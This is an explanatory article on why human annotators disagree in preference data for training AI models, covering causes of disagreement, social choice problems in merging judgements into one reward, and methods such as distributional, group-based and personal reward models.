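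Such a model can still help find tests that penalise reasonable behaviour. The researchers used one to rank the requests in WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores answers, and read the 50 it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge always scored the complying answer higher. For six of the unclear requests, a model had asked the user what they meant, and the judge scored that answer lower in five of the six cases.

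### Telling the causes apart

A majority vote treats all disagreements alike, but their remedies differ. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish failures to carry out the task, ambiguous instructions and differences in values. Taste and unclear requests need separate treatment too:

| Source of disagreement | How to detect it | Remedy |
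|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The annotator withdraws the judgement on a second look | Better training and checks |
| Unclear requests | People agree once the request includes the missing detail | Have the assistant ask, or cover both interpretations |
| Taste | Each person's choices are stable and follow features such as length | Let users choose |
| Moral or political values | Each person's choices are stable and follow their convictions | Decide openly whose views count |
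| Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | Agreement rises when the question defines or splits the word | Clearer instructions |

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested the method for mistakes on a different task. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written which. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it.

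In one pair of statements, the first was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as false but later withdrew that judgment, because the first statement gives a low price but no maximum. Two of the other annotators still accepted the reason that annotator had originally given.

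At least one such error appeared in 37.6% of the items. Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators. Some real disagreement remained, as items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels. But earlier annotators had already disagreed on these items, and judging logical relations depends less on taste than choosing between two letters does. Some annotators may also have withdrawn a defensible label after reading other people's reasons.

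It is easier to test whether annotators disagree because they interpret a word differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Presumably some annotators had given safety more weight than others did in their overall preference. But most of the disagreement remained, so either "helpfulness" and "safety" are still ambiguous or people disagree for other reasons.

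For taste and values, the essential test is to ask the same person again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that a single forced choice from each annotator can't reveal why people disagree, however many annotators there are. Three very different situations produce the same even split:

| Situation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Choose "can't say" if allowed |
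|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all toss coins | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same question again identifies the second situation, and offering a "can't say" option separates the other two. Saravanan and colleagues also showed that you can measure lasting disagreement by taking the rate at which two people disagree and subtracting the rate at which one person changes their answer. If two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs, and one annotator changes their answer on 15%, lasting differences account for 12 percentage points of the disagreement and wavering for the other 15.

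The proof assumes that a person's second judgement isn't influenced by remembering the first. If it is, people will look more settled than they are. The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers' simulations used 512 single judgements and up to 64 repeated ones for each pair of answers, while HelpSteer2 has three to five per pair. A developer can't afford that many for every pair, but can average the difference over thousands of pairs to estimate how much of the whole dataset's disagreement is lasting.

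Asking annotators the same question again doesn't distinguish taste from values, because both are stable. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at what each person's choices depend on. Oesterling and colleagues do this from the labels alone. They record which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, and fit a simple rule to each annotator's labels. Each rule treats a text as safe unless certain concepts appear. In tests on labels from language models, the rules predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly.

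Comparing the rules shows where annotators differ. An annotator who calls harmless replies unsafe whenever the user mentions weapons may be mistakenly judging the user's message instead of the reply. The researchers also found systematic differences between demographic groups in the *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of conversation safety ratings with many raters per item. They admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate. For example, instructions that forbid "offensive language" don't specify whether a history lesson may quote a slur, and anyone who clarifies them has to take a side.

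### The part played by background

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings, to elicit disagreement. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and the researchers encouraged them to raise subjects that reflected their values or divided their communities. Before the conversations, participants rated how much different qualities matter in an assistant, from 0 to 100. They mostly agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values had an average rating of 54, with answers spread widely across the scale.

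The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may come from differences in topic, which participants chose themselves and which also affected the ranking. Random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. But people still differed when they asked the same thing, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

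In PRISM's US-representative sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random. Chance alone would give 25%, so people do share some preferences. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, so the dataset may understate how much people differ worldwide.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The study also found that, by default, none of four answers from a language model expressed traditional values in most cases. Annotators can't disagree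 about an option they never see, so ordinary preference data may make people look more alike than they are.

Broad demographic labels can also hide differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examines ratings of how harmful AI-generated images are. It divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Generation Z scored 1.03 and women 1.04, barely above 1. But Black raters from Generation Z scored 1.38, compared with 1.19 for White and 1.12 for Latino raters of the same generation. A developer who balanced annotators only by age or gender could miss these differences. The scores are still group averages, so they don't show what any one person will find harmful.

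### Is disagreement mostly noise?

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets and looks for ways to monitor and pay annotators so that they take more care. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, observe that some annotators value detailed explanations and others favour strict refusals, and they also count this as noise in the training data. If disagreement is noise, developers can collect several judgements per pair and use the majority judgement to correct mistakes.

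Two results seem to support this view. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators withdrew about 11% of their own reasons. In the summarisation project, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would have this effect if it removed random slips, but it would help just as much if a fixed minority of people had different taste, because a random group of three usually contains more people from the majority. Saravanan and colleagues identified this ambiguity.

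Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, traced only 14% and 24% of the disputes in their samples to errors. This category covers disputes over answers that contain errors. Some annotators may have missed the errors, and others may have noticed them but thought them unimportant, so not all of these disputes came from annotators' mistakes. Many of them also had other causes.

Other evidence suggests that annotators differ in lasting ways. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained reward models on choices made by four fifths of its annotators. The models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's 69.6% of the time. Random disagreement alone probably would not produce this drop. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses the VariErr data and finds that both stable differences between annotators and the difficulty of the items contribute to disagreement, though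 the dataset has only four annotators.

The error percentages may still understate the noise, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. If someone clicks carelessly on a pair in which one answer is much longer, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length. Some disagreement must also come from people who would change their own answer if asked again. The evidence is against treating most disagreement as mistakes, but it doesn't establish how much of the rest is lasting, since Zhang and colleagues did not ask the same annotators again.

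## Merging conflicting judgements into one reward

Some disagreement remains after every clarification because people want different things, but a single reward function still has to give each answer one number. Aggregation (combining several people's judgements into one label, ranking or reward) therefore determines whose wishes an assistant follows. Mathematicians and economists have studied the same problem in elections since the eighteenth century, in a field called social choice theory.

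### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 51% of people mildly prefer a blunt answer, which is worth 1 to each of them, and 49% strongly prefer a gentle one, which is worth 10 to each of them. Each person values the other answer at 0. Averaged over everyone, the blunt answer is worth 0.51 and the gentle one 4.9. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, the blunt answer wins 51% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the blunt answer a reward 0.04 higher than the gentle one, and training that optimises this reward hard enough produces an assistant that is always blunt. The comparisons would be the same if the 51% had the strong preference and the 49% had the mild one.

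How consistently people choose can reveal some of the strength of their preferences. If each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with these values as rewards, people with the mild preference pick the blunt answer only 73% of the time, while the others almost always pick the gentle one. The gentle answer then wins 63% of comparisons. But this works only if people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. If the values were 5 and 50, the ratio would be the same, but the first group would pick the blunt answer 99% of the time, and the blunt answer would win again.

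*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. An assistant helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the grant to afford college.

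It isn't obvious that a developer should add up the strengths of different people's preferences, though. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the scale of each person's utilities arbitrary, so it provides no basis for calling one person's preference ten times as strong as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

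### How a third answer changes the winner

Even without differences in strength, a pooled reward can rank answers in a surprising order. Suppose 60% of people rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
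| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

This is because the best fit matches each answer's total wins but not necessarily its wins against each rival. For A, the model predicts 42% against B and 78% against C. Both figures are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 1.2. If an answer's predicted total were too low, training would raise its reward, because that would reduce the average penalty. A higher reward increases all of an answer's predicted wins, so answers with higher totals end up with higher rewards.

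Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning follows this rule whenever there is hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The resulting order also matches the order of average value if, roughly, hidden context causes the same kind of random variation in the value of every answer. Information about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because its value varies far more between users than the value of most other content.

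There is a case for putting B first, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. If everyone values a first place at 2, a second place at 1 and a last place at 0, the average values are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which are the totals in the table. But if the people who rank A first value it at 10, A's average rises to 6 and B's stays at 1.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Borda count favours compromises, and that its critics say it rewards blandness.

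Removing C from the data changes the order of A and B, which is harder to defend. Only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it 60 to 40, so A comes first. C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below the original. Including it puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the sample. Its guarantee requires that small changes to an answer change people's choices only slightly, which isn't true of a paraphrase that everyone finds worse.

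The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but users who know that their ratings shape a product might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences.

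Developers often replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rewards then follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats by majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. Replacing the judgements has changed which answer the assistant will give, though it looks like routine data cleaning.

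### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, as it does for a single annotator whose choices form a cycle.

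The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every such difficulty. If there are at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on any third option.
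- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Much of this applies to a pooled reward. An assistant can give far more than three answers to almost any request, and a reward function always gives them a complete and transitive ranking. With unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry model respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it has to break the third condition, which it does when the presence of C reverses the order of A and B.

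Other assumptions may not hold, and developers can avoid the problem when one of them fails. People's preferences may follow a pattern. If they disagree only about length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Developers can also collect ratings of how good each answer is, not just rankings, if they are willing to compare how strong different people's preferences are. And an assistant doesn't need one ranking for everybody, because it can vary its answers or treat users differently.

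Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, skips the reward and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In Condorcet's cycle, the assistant gives each of the three answers a third of the time. When 60% rank A-B-C and 40% rank B-C-A, it always gives A, whether or not C is in the data. But it also always gives the blunt answer that 51% mildly prefer, because the method still counts choices without measuring how much they matter to people.

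### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Bradley–Terry model respects unanimity only if it can score every answer independently. Real reward models have to generalise to new answers, so they calculate scores from features that answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested it against two conditions:

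- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the first gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weights produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward produces that ranking.

They proved that the Bradley–Terry model can fail both, even when the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. So can any other method that minimises a penalty of the usual convex shape. Their proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show the idea. In this example, 60% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0:

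| Answer | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers S to R, yet R gets the higher reward. The fitted weights, about 0.2 and 0.1, suit the comparisons between answers that differ a lot. R and S have nearly the same features, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the penalty.

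Using only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind can still violate unanimity. They designed a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), describes a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

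The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common or serious. Swapping R and S would hardly matter to anyone, since the two answers are almost the same. Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. Large reward models also adjust their features during training. But Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer types of reward model.

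### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad a merged reward can be for people on average. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to that of the policy training produces. A distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of the value they could have had. They scale each person's values from 0 to 1, and a number k sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If k is 1, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time. If k is 10, they almost always do.

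With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 when k is 1 and 5.0 when k is 10. The blunt and gentle answers show why. Keep the values of 1 and 10, which correspond to k = 10, but suppose that only 32% of people strongly prefer the gentle answer. They pick it every time, and the other 68% pick it 27% of the time, so it wins 50% of comparisons. Its average value is 3.2, while the blunt answer's is 0.68. If there are many blunt answers and one gentle one, every comparison is a coin toss and no method can tell which answer is the valuable one.

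Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is weaker, since its distortion is at least about k when k is large and could be as high as 25 when k is 10. These figures leave out the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a limit on that movement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the assistant can hardly ever give. The fit then concentrates on that answer and may misjudge the two that the assistant has to choose between.

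However, Kazusato Oko and colleagues proved in 2026 that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to k if both answers in each comparison are independent samples from the earlier model and the developer caps the fitted rewards. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) summarises that result. All these figures describe the worst case, so they don't measure how much value today's assistants lose.

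A second judgement from each person would help. If the same people also compared the gentle answer with another blunt one, about 37% would pick the gentle answer both times, against 25% if everyone chose at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a training method that uses this information by pairing each judgement with another by the same user.

### Rewards with a mean and a spread

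Distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards, keep some information about disagreement. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer has a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The spread lets a developer penalise answers that divide people.

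They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't include which criterion was used for each pair. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards did so for 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate at identifying the more helpful of two harmless answers (66.2% against 68.2%).

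This kind of caution works well when the low rewards come from people who noticed a danger, but it can also suppress what a minority needs. Suppose including information about the Pell Grant has a reward of 10 for 20% of users and −1 for the other 80%. The average reward is 1.2, so the assistant should include it. But the lowest 1% of rewards are all −1, and leaving the information out has a reward of 0, so a rule based on the lowest 1% would exclude it.

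Comparisons also can't determine how large the spreads are, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two anchors, which are fixed thresholds for a fair answer and a good one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, its mean must be 1 and its spread 2. If 98% put it above the lower threshold instead, the mean is still 1 but the spread is only about 1.

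Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on MultiPref, where annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer, accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with a mean and spread, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors added. On a second test, PPE-P, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3% and the anchored models did not beat it, although they did when trained on some other datasets.

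The anchor labels came from other AI models, because existing datasets rarely include such labels from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model's labels, which the Bradley–Terry models in the comparison didn't get. A single model's rating of an answer also contains no information about how much people disagree. The method would be more convincing as a measure of disagreement if several people supplied the labels.

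### Protecting the worst-off group

The spread of judgements about an answer doesn't show who dislikes it. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the assistant to make the lowest group average as high as possible. This prevents a majority from outvoting everyone else.

The result depends heavily on how the developer scales the groups' rewards. If the blunt answer is worth 1 to one group and the gentle answer is worth 10 to the other, the assistant gives both groups the same average reward, 0.91, by being blunt 91% of the time. Always being gentle would give an average of 4.9 across everyone, but nothing to the group that prefers bluntness. If the developer rescales the rewards so that each group's favourite is worth 1, the assistant should be blunt half the time. Comparisons alone don't determine which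 scale is right.

A related method trains the assistant to reduce whichever group's training penalty is largest. Brodkey and colleagues object that this protects a group only while its penalty is the largest. A group whose members often choose at random will always have a high penalty, and training may concentrate on it while another group gets answers far worse than it could have had.

Their own method compares each group with the best that a single fixed mix of answers could do for that group. The assistant knows which groups a user belongs to, keeps a mix of answers for each group, and blends the mixes for users who belong to several. To test it, they used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turned these into one simulated comparison per person, and defined six overlapping groups, including everyone, coffee experts and people with children. They then calculated how much better the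 best fixed mix would have been for the group that fared worst:

| Method | Ratio for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 |
| Random choice of coffee | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 |

A ratio of 1 means that the method did as well as the best fixed mix. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have been better off with a coffee chosen at random. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. In theory, losses can be unlimited under that condition, though here they were modest. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than judging an assistant's answers.

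The method protects only the groups on its list. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement, after looking at some of the ratings. For an assistant, someone would have to decide whether to define groups by religion, income, dialect or disability, and the company would then have to find out which users belong to each group. Broad categories such as age can hide disagreement within them, but narrower groups need more data. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one with 10%.

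### A reward for each person

Personal reward models take the user as an additional input, so the same answer can have different rewards for different people. Most users provide too few judgements to train a model from scratch. The methods that Brodkey and colleagues review therefore learn a shared set of features and estimate how each person weighs them, or group similar users together. If half of users value only the blunt answer and half only the gentle one, a personal policy can satisfy everybody, while any single policy satisfies half of them on average.

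In another experiment, Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six explanations of why the sky is blue as each of sixteen characters, who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Tailoring the explanation to groups of these characters reduced the worst group's ratio to 1.07, from 1.36 with Nash learning for everyone. This is only weak evidence about personal rewards for real users, because the model made up the characters' tastes and the method tailored answers to groups rather than to individuals.

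Estimating one person's taste is hard. If someone picks the shorter answer in 14 of 20 comparisons, the estimated reward gap is about 0.85, but the 95% range is roughly −0.1 to 1.8. Because that range includes zero, the developer can't be sure that this person prefers short answers. Combining data from similar users narrows the range, but it may give someone their group's taste instead of their own.

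A greater difficulty is that some standards should be the same for everyone. A personal reward for someone who enjoys flattery will favour flattery, and one for someone who distrusts vaccines may favour false claims about them. The reward also reflects the preferences of the person who asks, even when the answer affects someone else. Someone who likes medical detail could ask for an explanation of a diagnosis for their frightened father and get one that is too detailed for him. A developer can allow personal rewards for length and tone while keeping one standard for accuracy and safety, but then has to decide which preferences are matters of taste. For instance, one user might see a refusal to discuss a political subject as a matter of safety, while another sees it as a matter of tone.

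### Rewarding any acceptable answer

People who prefer different answers may still find the same answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing people to choose one answer hides this. For example, when asked when Malaysia became independent, one person might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another might say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both people might accept either date, but a reward based on the more popular answer teaches the assistant only that one.

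Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 requests about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each request had three answers, and three people separately marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of requests, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. In one case, all three people accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two of them also accepted an answer that discussed the language's role in national identity.

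The 79% figure shows that people often accept several answers, but it isn't evidence that they agree about which ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If each person had accepted each answer with a 65% chance, regardless of what it said, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of underlying agreement, although the paper presents only a few examples.

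Chua and colleagues diagnose the problem but do not propose a training method. A simple method would assign a reward of 1 to every answer that most people accept and 0 to every other answer. Training would then raise the probabilities of all acceptable answers by the same factor, so the penalty for moving away from the earlier model would preserve that model's variety.

The main objection is that a barely acceptable answer would get the same reward as an excellent one, so training would not encourage anything better. The majority would still decide what is acceptable, and an answer that only a minority finds valuable would get no reward. If most people accept both the blunt and the gentle answer, the two get the same reward, even though 49% of people strongly prefer the gentle one.

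## How preference data is designed around these problems

Before annotators judge any answers, a developer has to decide what to ask, whom to ask, how many people should judge each item and what to store. Each decision can reduce one of the three obstacles while making another worse.

### Comparisons and ratings

An annotator can compare two answers or rate each one separately. Comparing is easier because the annotator doesn't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means and apply it consistently. It also prevents some false disagreement. Suppose a generous annotator would give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, while a strict one would give them a 3 and a 2. Both think A is better, but if the strict annotator rates only A and the generous one rates only B, B gets the higher score, 4 to 3.

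But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. If both explanations of the father's diagnosis name the wrong illness, one is still labeled as better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible rating and can also learn from the labels "good", "normal" and "bad". Adding these labels to the comparisons raised average accuracy on three tests of reward models by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and lowered accuracy on a fourth. The main benefit is that each score rates an answer on its own, so a developer can set a threshold for an acceptable answer.

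Ratings are usually quicker to give than comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) notes that people can rate climate denial as harmful almost without effort, while saying which of two explanations of climate change is better is harder but more informative. It identifies a simple setting in which a mix of ratings and comparisons produces more accurate scores than the same budget spent on either alone. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that comparisons are much better for ordering the top answers once those have been identified. With eight answers, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while giving each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then comparing the best three with each other takes 11.

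Lambert explains that some datasets turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. The resulting comparison no longer shows whether the two answers were rated 5 and 1 or 5 and 4.

### Ties and strength of preference

A forced choice makes an indifferent annotator look like one with a preference. Offering "about the same" as an option avoids this, although it also gives hurried annotators an easy way out. The reward model then needs a rule for ties. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes one from an earlier project, which in effect counts a tie as half a win for each answer:

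penalty for a tie = −½ · [ ln p + ln(1 − p) ]

The penalty for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when p, the predicted chance that A wins, is 0.5. It rises to 0.81 if the model scores the answers 1 apart, so training on ties pulls the scores together, just as an even split does. A developer who wants to distinguish ties from even splits later has to record ties with their own label.

Annotators can also say how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why this matters with two models that answer the same three requests. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one request, an improvement worth 100. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each, so it wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method can always find the model a developer would prefer if its only data are comparisons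 between answers to the same request, because such data don't show how much one request matters relative to another.

One remedy comes from economics. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one, producing more than 25,000 judgements. They reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. The value was 6.34 when the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 when both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal.

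A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This is a weak test, because the second model's training data contained nothing about the scale of the amounts. Models trained on the amounts also did better on Arena-Hard, which is a more relevant test.

Asking for amounts could bring back an old inconsistency, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Asking for amounts also doesn't resolve disagreement between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by how much that person's amounts vary, so that someone who names large amounts doesn't dominate. This treats everyone's preferences as about equally strong overall, which may be false. They say they aim to serve the developer's preference rather than combine several people's.

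### Choosing the annotators

Users know what they wanted from a request, including things they didn't write down, but they tend to approve of flattery and often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Paid annotators can check the facts but have to guess what the user wanted.

Developers also have to choose whose views the data should represent. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite a project in which women journalists labelled harassment directed at them. They estimate that collecting a representative range of views on each item requires dozens or even hundreds of people. Another project they cite asked 641 people about toxicity, but could cover only 15 texts.

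Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much the choice of raters affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to requests about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Some answers were offensive because they came from a deliberately unfiltered model.

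Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The paper describes these differences as 18%, 27% (27.9% in the abstract) and 44%, but they are differences in odds, not in probability. For example, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer's toxicity above some level, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance.

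The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized open models on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers:

| Groups compared | Measure | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity, 0 to 1 | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
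| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness, 0 or 1 | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

The choice of annotators affects the assistant, though only slightly here. GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberals and White participants, so the results don't show that either group judges it better.

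### One standard or the annotator's own view

A prescriptive instruction tells annotators to apply a standard that the developer has written down, while a descriptive one asks for their own view. Röttger and colleagues, who proposed this distinction, tested it on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled every post as hateful or not:

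| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa of 0.20 implies that the first group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one label was much more common than the other. A short definition didn't help. Without detailed guidelines, people who were supposed to apply a common standard seem to have applied their own.

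Detailed guidelines greatly reduce disagreement, but they bring back the problem of writing down everything that matters. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, and annotators still have to use their own judgement wherever guidelines have a gap. High agreement doesn't make the standard right, since annotators can all apply a bad rule in the same way. Someone still has to decide whose standard to use, though outsiders can read a written standard and object to it.

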